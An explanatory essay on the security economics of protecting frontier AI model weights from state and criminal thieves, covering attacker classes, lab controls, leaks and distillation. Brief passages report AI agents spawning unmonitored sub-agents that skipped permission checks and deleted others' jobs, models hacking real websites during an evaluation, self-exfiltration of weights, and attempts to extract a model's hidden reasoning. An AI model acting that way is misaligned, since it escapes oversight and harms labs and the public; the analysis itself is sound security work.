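# The Security Economics of Protecting AI Model Weights from Well-Resourced Attackers

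## What are model weights, and who would try to steal them?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. Anyone who has them and enough computer chips can run the model, even without the permission of the company that made it. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly keep their weights secret, and states have reasons to want them. The security economics of model weights is the study of what a theft is worth, what it costs to carry out and to prevent, and whether the people who could prevent it have enough reason to pay.

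### The file

A model of this kind is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units. A weight is the strength of the connection between two units. During training, the developer feeds the network huge quantities of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. The finished weights are a very long list of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

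*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues published by RAND, an American policy research organisation, explains why the weights are the natural thing to steal. Later work has adopted its vocabulary. A rival who wants to reproduce the weights independently needs the chips, the training data and the developer's accumulated technique. A thief with a copy needs only chips for inference (running the finished model to answer requests) and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the price of inference at the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

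The file's size depends on the number of weights and how many bytes each one takes. One trillion weights at two bytes each make 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Developers can round the weights to save space. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and would take 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, but its file is only about 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per weight.

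Copying 2 terabytes over an ordinary one-gigabit connection takes about four and a half hours. That is quick, but it is a lot of data to move unnoticed, so RAND counts the size of frontier models as a help to the defender. A lab can add to this advantage with an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes ever leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, which is one two-hundredth of a 2-terabyte file, whatever route they took.

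Model weights earn money only while they are loaded in the memory of working chips, and one chip often cannot hold them. Yuan, Xi and Liu (2026), in *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control*, simulated large models spread over 32 chips, and each chip's share of the largest was still 48.75 gigabytes. A lab with many customers needs many such groups of chips. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, notes that inference runs on rented chips, in data centres shared by several companies, and in many parts of the world, while the weights stay the same across millions of requests. An attacker needs only one copy, and each copy the lab deploys is another place to steal it from.

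### Theft of weights, theft of methods, misuse of the service

Most people reach a frontier model through an app or a programming interface. The lab receives every request, so it can refuse some, keep records and close accounts. A customer who tricks the model into answering a forbidden question still depends on the lab for the next answer. A customer can also train a second model on a large number of the first model's answers. This technique, called distillation, copies some of the first model's abilities without taking its weights.

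Someone who holds the weights has no such dependence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove the safeguards, many of which are in the weights, and pass on an unconstrained version. The lab could not monitor, correct or recall that copy. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give a lab some reason to be careful.

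Thieves can also steal training methods, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the 2024 report, defines as the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train them. One example is the technique of tuning a model on people's ratings of its answers. A spy who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but would have had the means to make all later models much more useful.

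Weights are also easier to confine than methods. They are a discrete object that a lab can keep on a few servers, while methods are spread across code, documents and employees' memories, and an engineer can give one away in conversation. A lab could therefore guard its weights perfectly and still leak the methods for training their successors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them.

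### Attackers and the levels of defence against them

Some software flaws let an outsider do things the owner never intended. An exploit is code or a technique that uses such a flaw to gain access. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so they have had zero days to do so. An insider is an employee, a contractor or a supplier's employee who misuses legitimate access for money, out of a grievance or under threat. Exfiltration, the final step of a theft, is moving the stolen data out of the owner's systems.

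A real operation combines several such steps. RAND lists 38 of them in nine categories, from attacks on outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins, and found evidence that attackers had already used the great majority somewhere. It then sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources they can put into a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop attackers in that class.

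| Class | Typical attacker | Staff | Time | Budget | Starting position | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: likely stops most |
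| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; insiders have access but far fewer resources | SL3: likely stops them |
| OC4 | Leading state groups, standard operations | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover | SL4: likely stops most |
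| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5: could plausibly stop most |

The last column abbreviates RAND's hedged wording, and even the hedged claim is weak at the top of the scale. Some labs have publicly committed to stopping OC3 attackers, while others have made no public commitment.

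The well-resourced attackers, states and state-backed groups, are in the bottom two rows, which differ mostly in the priority given to an operation. A top state mounts only a handful of OC5 operations, but according to RAND it can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. A model can therefore attract a hundred-person team without being a top national priority. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard from a non-profit task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect the top class of attacker to take an interest once a lab comes close to automating AI research, because a model that speeds up the development of better models has strategic as well as commercial value.

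RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates, even though a disgruntled researcher may have no budget. It does so because a robust defence against either takes a similar level of investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and asked its experts to rate how feasible each kind of attack is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Finding and using a single zero-day scores 1 for amateurs, 4 for crime syndicates and 5 for states. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for every class below OC4, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. A countermeasure enters the scale at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it is meant to stop. The scores are rough averages and assume a target with only basic security. The experts also agreed much less about states than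 about criminals, so the scale is least certain for the attackers that matter most for frontier weights. It may also be too optimistic, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

A state that already has exploits and a network of compromised machines can reuse them, so one more operation costs much less than building the full capability, according to RAND. The budget column therefore does not show the price of a single theft. Repeated attempts also raise the attacker's odds. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be about 64 per cent.

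Bengio and colleagues report that no theft of a frontier lab's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This is only modestly reassuring, because state operations rarely come to light.

### Why those who could protect a system often do not

How far up this scale a lab climbs depends on incentives as well as engineering. The classic statement of this point is *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) by Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge. Anderson argued that insecurity is due at least as much to bad incentives as to technical flaws, because systems tend to fail when the party able to protect them does not suffer from the failure. Most of his colleagues treated insecurity as a technical problem to be solved with better access controls and encryption.

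Anderson opens with cash-machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else bears the loss. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent it more effectively. The size of a security budget is therefore a poor measure of protection, for AI labs as well as banks.

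An externality is a cost of someone's decision that falls on others. In an example Anderson borrows from the economist Hal Varian, a computer owner may happily pay $100 for software that protects the machine from attack, but not even $1 to keep criminals from using it to attack Amazon, because Amazon bears that harm. The victim may have no dealings with the owner, unlike in the cash machine case, where liability rules shifted the bank's loss to its own customers. The theft of model weights can also create externalities, because a stolen model can harm people who have never bought anything from the lab.

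Asymmetric information means that one side of a deal knows something important that the other cannot check. The usual example, from the economist George Akerlof, is the used-car market. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who assume even odds will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, and once buyers realize this, the price falls to $1,000 and only bad cars are left on the market. Anderson saw the same thing happening to security products. A lab's customers are much like the car buyers. Few of them can tell a well-guarded data centre from a badly guarded one, so few will pay extra for the good one.

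The same paper argues that attack is easier than defence. In its example, a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year will find far more, but probably not that one. Anderson gives the defender a 10 per cent chance of having found it after a year, but the paper's own inputs give 1 per cent, which strengthens the argument. The model assumes that bugs are plentiful and that different testers find different ones. Anderson's solution is to make the security-critical part of a system small enough for the defender to find all its bugs, though commercial pressure usually works against that.

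Anderson and Varian organised the first workshop on the economics of information security in June 2002, as Anderson recalled in *Security Economics*, and the subject later influenced public policy. Economists have begun to apply it to AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that the incentives to make AI safe can have the same structure as the incentives to make software secure.

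### Gain against cost, on both sides

An attacker deciding whether to steal weights compares the expected gain with the cost. The attack is worthwhile when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *V* is what the weights are worth to the attacker, *p* is the chance that the operation succeeds, and *C* is its cost, including any penalty for getting caught. An operation at the OC4 ceiling of $10 million with a one-in-ten chance of success breaks even if the weights are worth $100 million. Governments do not always measure value in dollars, but they still have to choose between targets.

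The lab compares the expected loss from theft with the cost of defence. Suppose a measure costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. It pays for itself only if a theft would cost the lab more than $1 billion. The lab's loss may differ from the thief's gain, because the lab keeps its copy of the weights and can still sell access to the model.

That calculation includes only the private loss, which is the lab's own loss from the theft. The social loss is the total loss to everyone, including the lab. When the social loss is much larger than the private loss, a lab can correctly calculate that the $50 million measure isn't worth it for the lab, reject it, and leave the public worse off.

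## How well do AI labs protect weights today?

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the richest AI labs, do not have enough protection to stop a state, according to a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026. Security assessments put both at or just below SL3, the level that should stop crime syndicates. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the story.

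Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council staff member who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully meets SL3 and that SL3 is well below what a lab needs against China. Her remedies include cutting systems off from outside networks and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that such measures could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs' spending on security did not match their warnings about AI, and wanted the government to require more of them.

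Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precision of the rating, because an outside assessor can read documents and interview people but can't test whether an egress limit holds, and could miss a weakness as easily as a strength. The objection does less to rebut the main finding, because the dispute is over whether Anthropic reaches SL3, and Anthropic has said in its own publications that the most capable state attackers are beyond its defences.

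### What Anthropic says it does

Anthropic publishes more about its weight security than most companies would. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls for its more capable models, which it protects under a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic wrote this standard itself, and it is not equivalent to RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

Many thefts start with an employee's computer or password. Anthropic's employees can run only pre-approved software on their devices, which can block malicious code however it arrives. They log in with hardware keys tied to particular web domains, so a fake login page is much less likely to capture anything useful. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to the systems that hold weights.

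Even if the thief gets valid credentials, they should be useless on the thief's own machines, because Anthropic's systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. Users of privileged cloud accounts also have to log in again every hour. Anthropic divides its network into segments to keep an intruder in a less sensitive part from reaching the weights. It also uses two-party control, so a second employee has to approve any request for access to them.

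An attacker who reaches the weights still has to copy them out. Anthropic caps the rate at which data can leave sensitive environments and blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its perimeter. The tenth control is central monitoring, which collects logs from across the company and automatically searches them for anomalies. Anthropic gives no figure for its cap, but at one megabyte a second, a 2-terabyte file would take about 23 days to copy, compared with four and a half hours over an ordinary gigabit connection. The cap therefore gives Anthropic more time to detect a theft through monitoring, but the extra time helps only if somebody notices the transfer.

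These controls also hinder a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the lab's systems. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by the company's models.

### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop most attackers without state backing: cybercriminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or state programmes that specifically target the company, for instance with new chains of zero-days.

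The last exclusion, sophisticated insiders, presumably covers many of the engineers who keep the models running. Anthropic defines the term by access rather than skill, so it includes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. RAND puts insiders in OC3, the class of attackers that SL3 should stop. A lab that leaves its best-placed insiders out of its plans would therefore struggle to claim that it fully meets SL3, which is consistent with Rosen's remark. Two-party control makes theft harder for these insiders, because they have to deceive or recruit a colleague, but Anthropic doesn't claim that this is enough.

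Anthropic has also changed its reason for excluding state attackers from its security standard. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, it excluded them because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. By February 2026, its reason was that stopping them would take security investments beyond what it had achieved.

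The August report went further. According to Faisal, Anthropic conceded that it did not protect models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4 well enough, and added that no frontier developer met the standard. I give the claim about other developers less weight, because Anthropic cannot inspect their systems and its own shortfall looks better if everyone shares it.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, explains that the ten controls were the same in August, but that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them without identifying the six. Anthropic had a good reason to redact them, since attackers read these reports too, but customers cannot tell whether a given control covers every system or has large gaps. This is the same problem that used-car buyers face. The list of excluded attackers was no shorter in August, although the models had become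 more valuable. By then Anthropic had an internal model, known only as Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than anything it had released.

### What other labs promise

Other labs' publications on weight security are mostly promises about future models and reveal little about the controls in place today. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that 11 cover weight security. Some of these policies commit the developer to much more than others.

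Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. DeepMind added that its own adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic also treats SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry.

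xAI's framework of August 2025 has a target close to Anthropic's: security sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires security controls for models that reach its "High" capability threshold, and describes them mostly by type, such as access management and independent audits. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate controls. Meta's framework of February 2025 promises protection against hacking and exfiltration, but for its most dangerous category only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. That qualification leaves the decision with the company's own cost calculation.

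Leading Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have published the weights of many of their strongest models, so attackers don't need to steal those weights. The labs still have unreleased models and training methods to protect.

Some labs are also hiring people to counter state espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA. It quotes the head of the intelligence company Strider as saying that spies now target big technology companies the same way they target countries. This hiring suggests that the labs take the threat seriously, but it doesn't show how secure their weights are.

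### How much outsiders have checked

Very few outsiders have tested the labs' security with real access. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, and concluded that some top labs had pitiful defences against espionage (The Washington Times, 2024). Such interviews can reveal problems that a company would rather not publish, but unhappy employees may be the most likely to talk.

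Other critics work from the labs' documents. *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*, a LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic probably misses its own standard because of the cloud companies that run its models. Employees of Amazon or Google might be able to reach the weights on their employers' machines. The standard excludes state attackers, but a theft by these employees would not need a state's backing. Whether the critic is right depends on how well Anthropic has vetted its providers' controls, and outsiders cannot check that.

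Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two standards that auditors commonly use to check all sorts of businesses. Passing such an audit would not show that a lab could resist a hundred-person state team. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust with the power to order an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports had not done so for the August edition.

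One exercise gives an idea of what access would add. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own use of AI and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The exercise did not cover weight storage, but it identified specific flaws that engineers could repair, which is more useful to a defender than a rating from one to five.

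### What intruders have taken

Complete sets of weights have leaked before, though no theft from a frontier lab's most closely guarded systems has been confirmed. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan as a public download. Nobody needed to break in, because many people already had authorised copies, and Meta could not get the weights back.

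Two smaller companies have also had model weights leak. In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells story and image generation, and the weights of its image model spread online. In January 2024 the French lab Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Of the three leaks, only NovelAI's involved a break-in.

The known intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic did not reach model weights. Early in 2023, an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. *The New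 York Times* made the intrusion public in July 2024.

A few Anthropic contractors who worked for data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the problem in April 2026 from an outside tip, not its own monitoring, and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors got no weights or customer data.

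These cases are weak evidence that the inner defences work. No weights were taken, but nothing in the accounts shows that any of the intruders seriously tried to take them. An intruder who never gets near the weights can still do a lab real damage, because training methods can leak from places like an internal forum.

### Why the lack of known thefts proves little

How reassuring the clean public record of frontier labs is depends on how often a theft would become public.

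How strongly a lack of known thefts suggests good security depends on how often thefts are detected and disclosed. As an invented example, suppose that five labs each go two years without a known theft. Suppose also that each lab's yearly chance of a theft is 50 per cent under bad security and 5 per cent under good security. If nine in ten thefts become public, the probability of seeing no known thefts is about 0.25 per cent under bad security and 63 per cent under good security. That result is about 250 times likelier under good security, which makes it overwhelming evidence. If only one in ten thefts becomes public, the probabilities are 60 per cent and 95 per cent, so the same result is only about 1.6 times likelier under good security.

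Thefts of model weights could happen without becoming publicly known. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. A state that runs a stolen model in its own data centres has no reason to announce it. A lab that discovers a theft may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year about a lesser intrusion.

Anthropic's August report also describes an accident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources, and the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks. None of them were monitored, and Anthropic found out only because one deleted a large number of other people's jobs, according to ai.rud.is. thezvi describes another case, in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company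 noticed only in a later review. Both were failures to monitor AI agents, and the monitoring around the weights may well be better, but someone slowly copying the weights would be harder to notice than an agent deleting jobs.

Finally, the record may be clean because few capable attackers have made a serious attempt. A state can already get much of what it wants by paying for an account, training its own model on a lab model's answers (distillation), or downloading open weights. Anthropic wrote in August that it expects stealing weights to become more attractive by comparison as it verifies customers more strictly and makes distillation harder.

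## What is a stolen model worth to the thief?

A stolen model's value to a thief is its advantage over whatever the thief could have got another way. A rival that would otherwise have trained an equal model saves the cost of training it. A criminal gang would never have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so it saves nothing. The gang profits from the theft only if the stolen model can do something for it that a free one can't. The value *V* in the attacker's calculation therefore varies widely between thieves, even when they steal the same file.

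### What different thieves gain

The most obvious gain is avoiding the cost of training, which matters to companies and states that already train large models. This saving shrinks quickly. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) uses an estimate that the cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about fourfold a year as methods improve and chips get cheaper. At that rate, a model that costs $500 million to replace today would cost $250 million in six months and about $63 million in eighteen.

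Stealing a model also saves time, because even a rival with enough money has to wait for its own model to finish training. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic wrote that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. A Chinese lab that stole a public American model would gain roughly those few months. A country with no AI industry would also gain months rather than years, because it can already download a Chinese open-weight model for free.

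Intelligence services and criminals have more use for a model that does not refuse their requests. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development among the uses of a model without its safeguards. Some of those safeguards are filters outside the weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's public model Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5 but different filters. A thief who copied the public model's weights would therefore get the restricted model too.

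A spy service that runs its own copy of a model also avoids revealing secrets to the model's developer through its requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the Chinese lab DeepSeek relayed some of its customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic's model, without telling them. One customer was working with data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence, and the requests exposed live credentials for a Russian government database to an American company.

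An attacker with a copy of the model can also look for its weaknesses in private. One lab that wanted Claude's hidden reasoning sent it more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different trick to extract it. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful tricks in a larger campaign. Anthropic could observe these requests because they went through its service. Someone with the weights could run millions of trials unobserved, inspect the model's internal calculations, and then try the best attacks on the original. This would appeal most to a state whose opponents use the model in their government or armed forces.

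The last gain is help with the thief's own AI research. This help is worth most to a developer that is behind but has the chips and staff to catch up, and it comes mainly from using the model. Banerjee expects the file itself to reveal little beyond the model's architecture, unless the lab trained the model on internal documents, in which case a thief might get the lab's secrets by asking the model for them.

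A thief may struggle to profit from selling the stolen model. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee doubts it would if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Public use would also give the thief away, because a lab can train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase and then try the passphrase on any suspicious service. Activists might publish the weights for ideological reasons, but that would destroy most of the file's value to other thieves.

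### What the file does not include

A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model. In a simulation by Yuan and colleagues, one copy of a large model was spread over 32 chips. At that rate, a thief with 1,000 chips could run 31 copies, which is plenty for a team of hackers but far too few to serve a national economy. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than American developers, partly because of export controls, and any chip they use to run a stolen model can't be used to train their next one.

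The thief also needs engineers, because the weights don't include the software a lab's staff write to divide the model between chips, schedule requests and connect the model to tools such as a code editor. A leading Chinese lab already has similar software, but a criminal group might struggle to get the model running at a useful speed.

Finally, the thief does not get the next version. In early 2026 Anthropic released a new model while the Chinese lab MiniMax was distilling an older one. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A thief with the old weights would have had to break in again to get the new model. That could be much harder, because the lab would tighten its security if it discovered the first theft. Banerjee notes that a thief might therefore get only one chance, though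 several also seem possible. A state that expects only one has a reason to wait for a more valuable model, which is another possible explanation for the lack of known thefts.

### When answers cost more than training

Ord argued in 2025 that stolen weights could become less valuable as models use more computing power to answer each request. "Reasoning" models do better the longer they work on a problem before replying. In Ord's scenario, training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 while the computing power used for answers grows a hundredfold. A thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which falls every year, and would still have to pay for the computing power to run it. At the scale of a leading lab's service, running the model would cost far more than training it.

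Ord also gives a rule of thumb for how much worse a stolen model performs when the thief has too little computing power to run it as the lab does. Using ten times as much computing power to produce answers improves a model's results about as much as using five times as much to train it. A hundredfold increase is therefore worth about 25 times as much training. A thief with the lab's model but only a hundredth of its computing power for answers would get results like those of a model trained with one twenty-fifth of the computing power.

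Frontier training runs still seem to be growing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power they use grows roughly fivefold a year. Outside estimates are rough because labs publish little about this, but reported training costs have also risen since GPT-4. A thief therefore avoids a larger training cost than Ord's scenario implies.

Whether running a stolen model costs more than training it depends on how many answers the thief wants. At half a cent per thousand tokens, which was RAND's upper figure in 2024, $500 million buys 100 trillion tokens. A spy agency running 10,000 AI agents, each using 10 million tokens a day, would spend $500,000 a day and take nearly three years to spend the $500 million it had saved on training. A million such agents would spend that much in ten days. The best models may cost more to run than the 2024 price suggests, and at ten times that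 price, the 10,000 agents would take 100 days. Ord's argument therefore applies strongly to a thief who wants to serve the public or automate a large part of an economy, but only weakly to one with a short list of valuable tasks.

The value of stolen weights also depends on whether the lab does its heavy computing during training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. At each stage, the program searched through thousands of possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network could find alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, and repeated the process. Labs can do something similar with language models by having a slow, expensive version produce the training material for the next one. A thief who steals the resulting weights gets the benefit of that computing without having to do it. Ord accepts that the effects in this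 case are much less clear.

### Cheaper ways to get something similar

Distillation is the best-documented alternative to theft. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on the practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and said it greatly reduces the time and money they need to train a frontier model. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained this way.

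The advisory is better evidence that distillation happened than of how much it contributed. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models.

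In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, it had attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. These companies compete with Anthropic, and nobody outside Anthropic can check its counts. The counts also include different kinds of use. Most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Z.AI (also called Zhipu) over ten days in June were used to clean up material that Z.AI had already collected.

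Even so, the campaigns were far larger than necessary. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts that measurably improve another model on high-risk tasks. Distillation is also cheap. If the average exchange used 10,000 tokens at half a cent per thousand, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.5 million, a little less than RAND's ceiling for a standard state operation. At ten times the price, they would still have cost much less than training a leading model from scratch, though Alibaba would also have had to pay for its own training run.

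Distillation produces an incomplete copy of a model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Labs can also make their models' outputs less useful to distillers. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full reasoning, and the three agencies advise labs to alter answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Someone who steals the weights gets the actual model and can trust its answers as much as the lab's customers do. But Anthropic's own research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the transcripts used to train it contain little about either subject, and that the original model's safeguards do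 not transfer.

Open-weight models are cheaper still. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, drew so much attention that Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that its release compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. Anyone with enough chips can run such a model privately and try to remove its safeguards, so criminals and spies already have much of what they would want from stolen weights. They lack only the extra ability of the best closed models. The blogger at ai.rud.is thinks even this gap has closed, and considers Z.AI's GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5. Anthropic's estimate of a gap of a few months seems safer, because distilled models tend to look best on the tasks their makers targeted.

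Stolen training methods are the hardest of these to price. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, estimated that the leading labs' secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. That was one person's forecast, and a method's value depends on how long it stays useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give an advantage for only weeks before competitors discover or surpass them, while others may stay valuable for years. A thief who can't use a method can sell it to someone who can. The experts RAND consulted rated stealing training methods through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

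| Route | Cost | Risk to the taker | What the taker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Free download, plus chips to run it | Very little | A model some months behind the frontier |
| Distillation | Perhaps millions of dollars for access, plus a training run | Closed accounts and public accusations | Some of the original's abilities, with new material after each release |
| Theft of methods | As little as a conversation, plus full training runs | Prosecution of the people involved | No model at first, but possibly better models for years |
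| Theft of weights | Up to $10 million for a standard state operation, plus chips | Prosecution, diplomatic trouble and tighter security | An exact copy that never improves by itself |

### If the cheaper routes close

Anthropic argued in August that closing the other routes to using a model without its safeguards makes weight theft relatively more attractive, because each barrier, including longer retention of customers' data, makes those routes more expensive. ai.rud.is calls this plausible.

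Suppose a model's weights are worth $500 million to a state, which could instead spend $10 million on distillation to get a model worth $400 million. Theft would then add only $110 million. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the expected gain is $11 million, barely more than the $10 million the theft would cost. If better defences against distillation cut the value of the distilled model to $200 million, theft would add $310 million and the expected gain would rise to $31 million, even though the weights are worth no more than before.

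Open-weight models reduce the value of theft, as Banerjee points out. If the same state could download a model worth $450 million for free, theft would add only $50 million. The expected gain would be $5 million, less than the operation would cost.

There is some evidence that attackers switch routes when one gets harder. Z.AI first tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities, but Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then turned to the next easiest sources of answers rather than a break-in. They used an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Labs would probably have to close most of the easy sources before stealing weights became the obvious next step.

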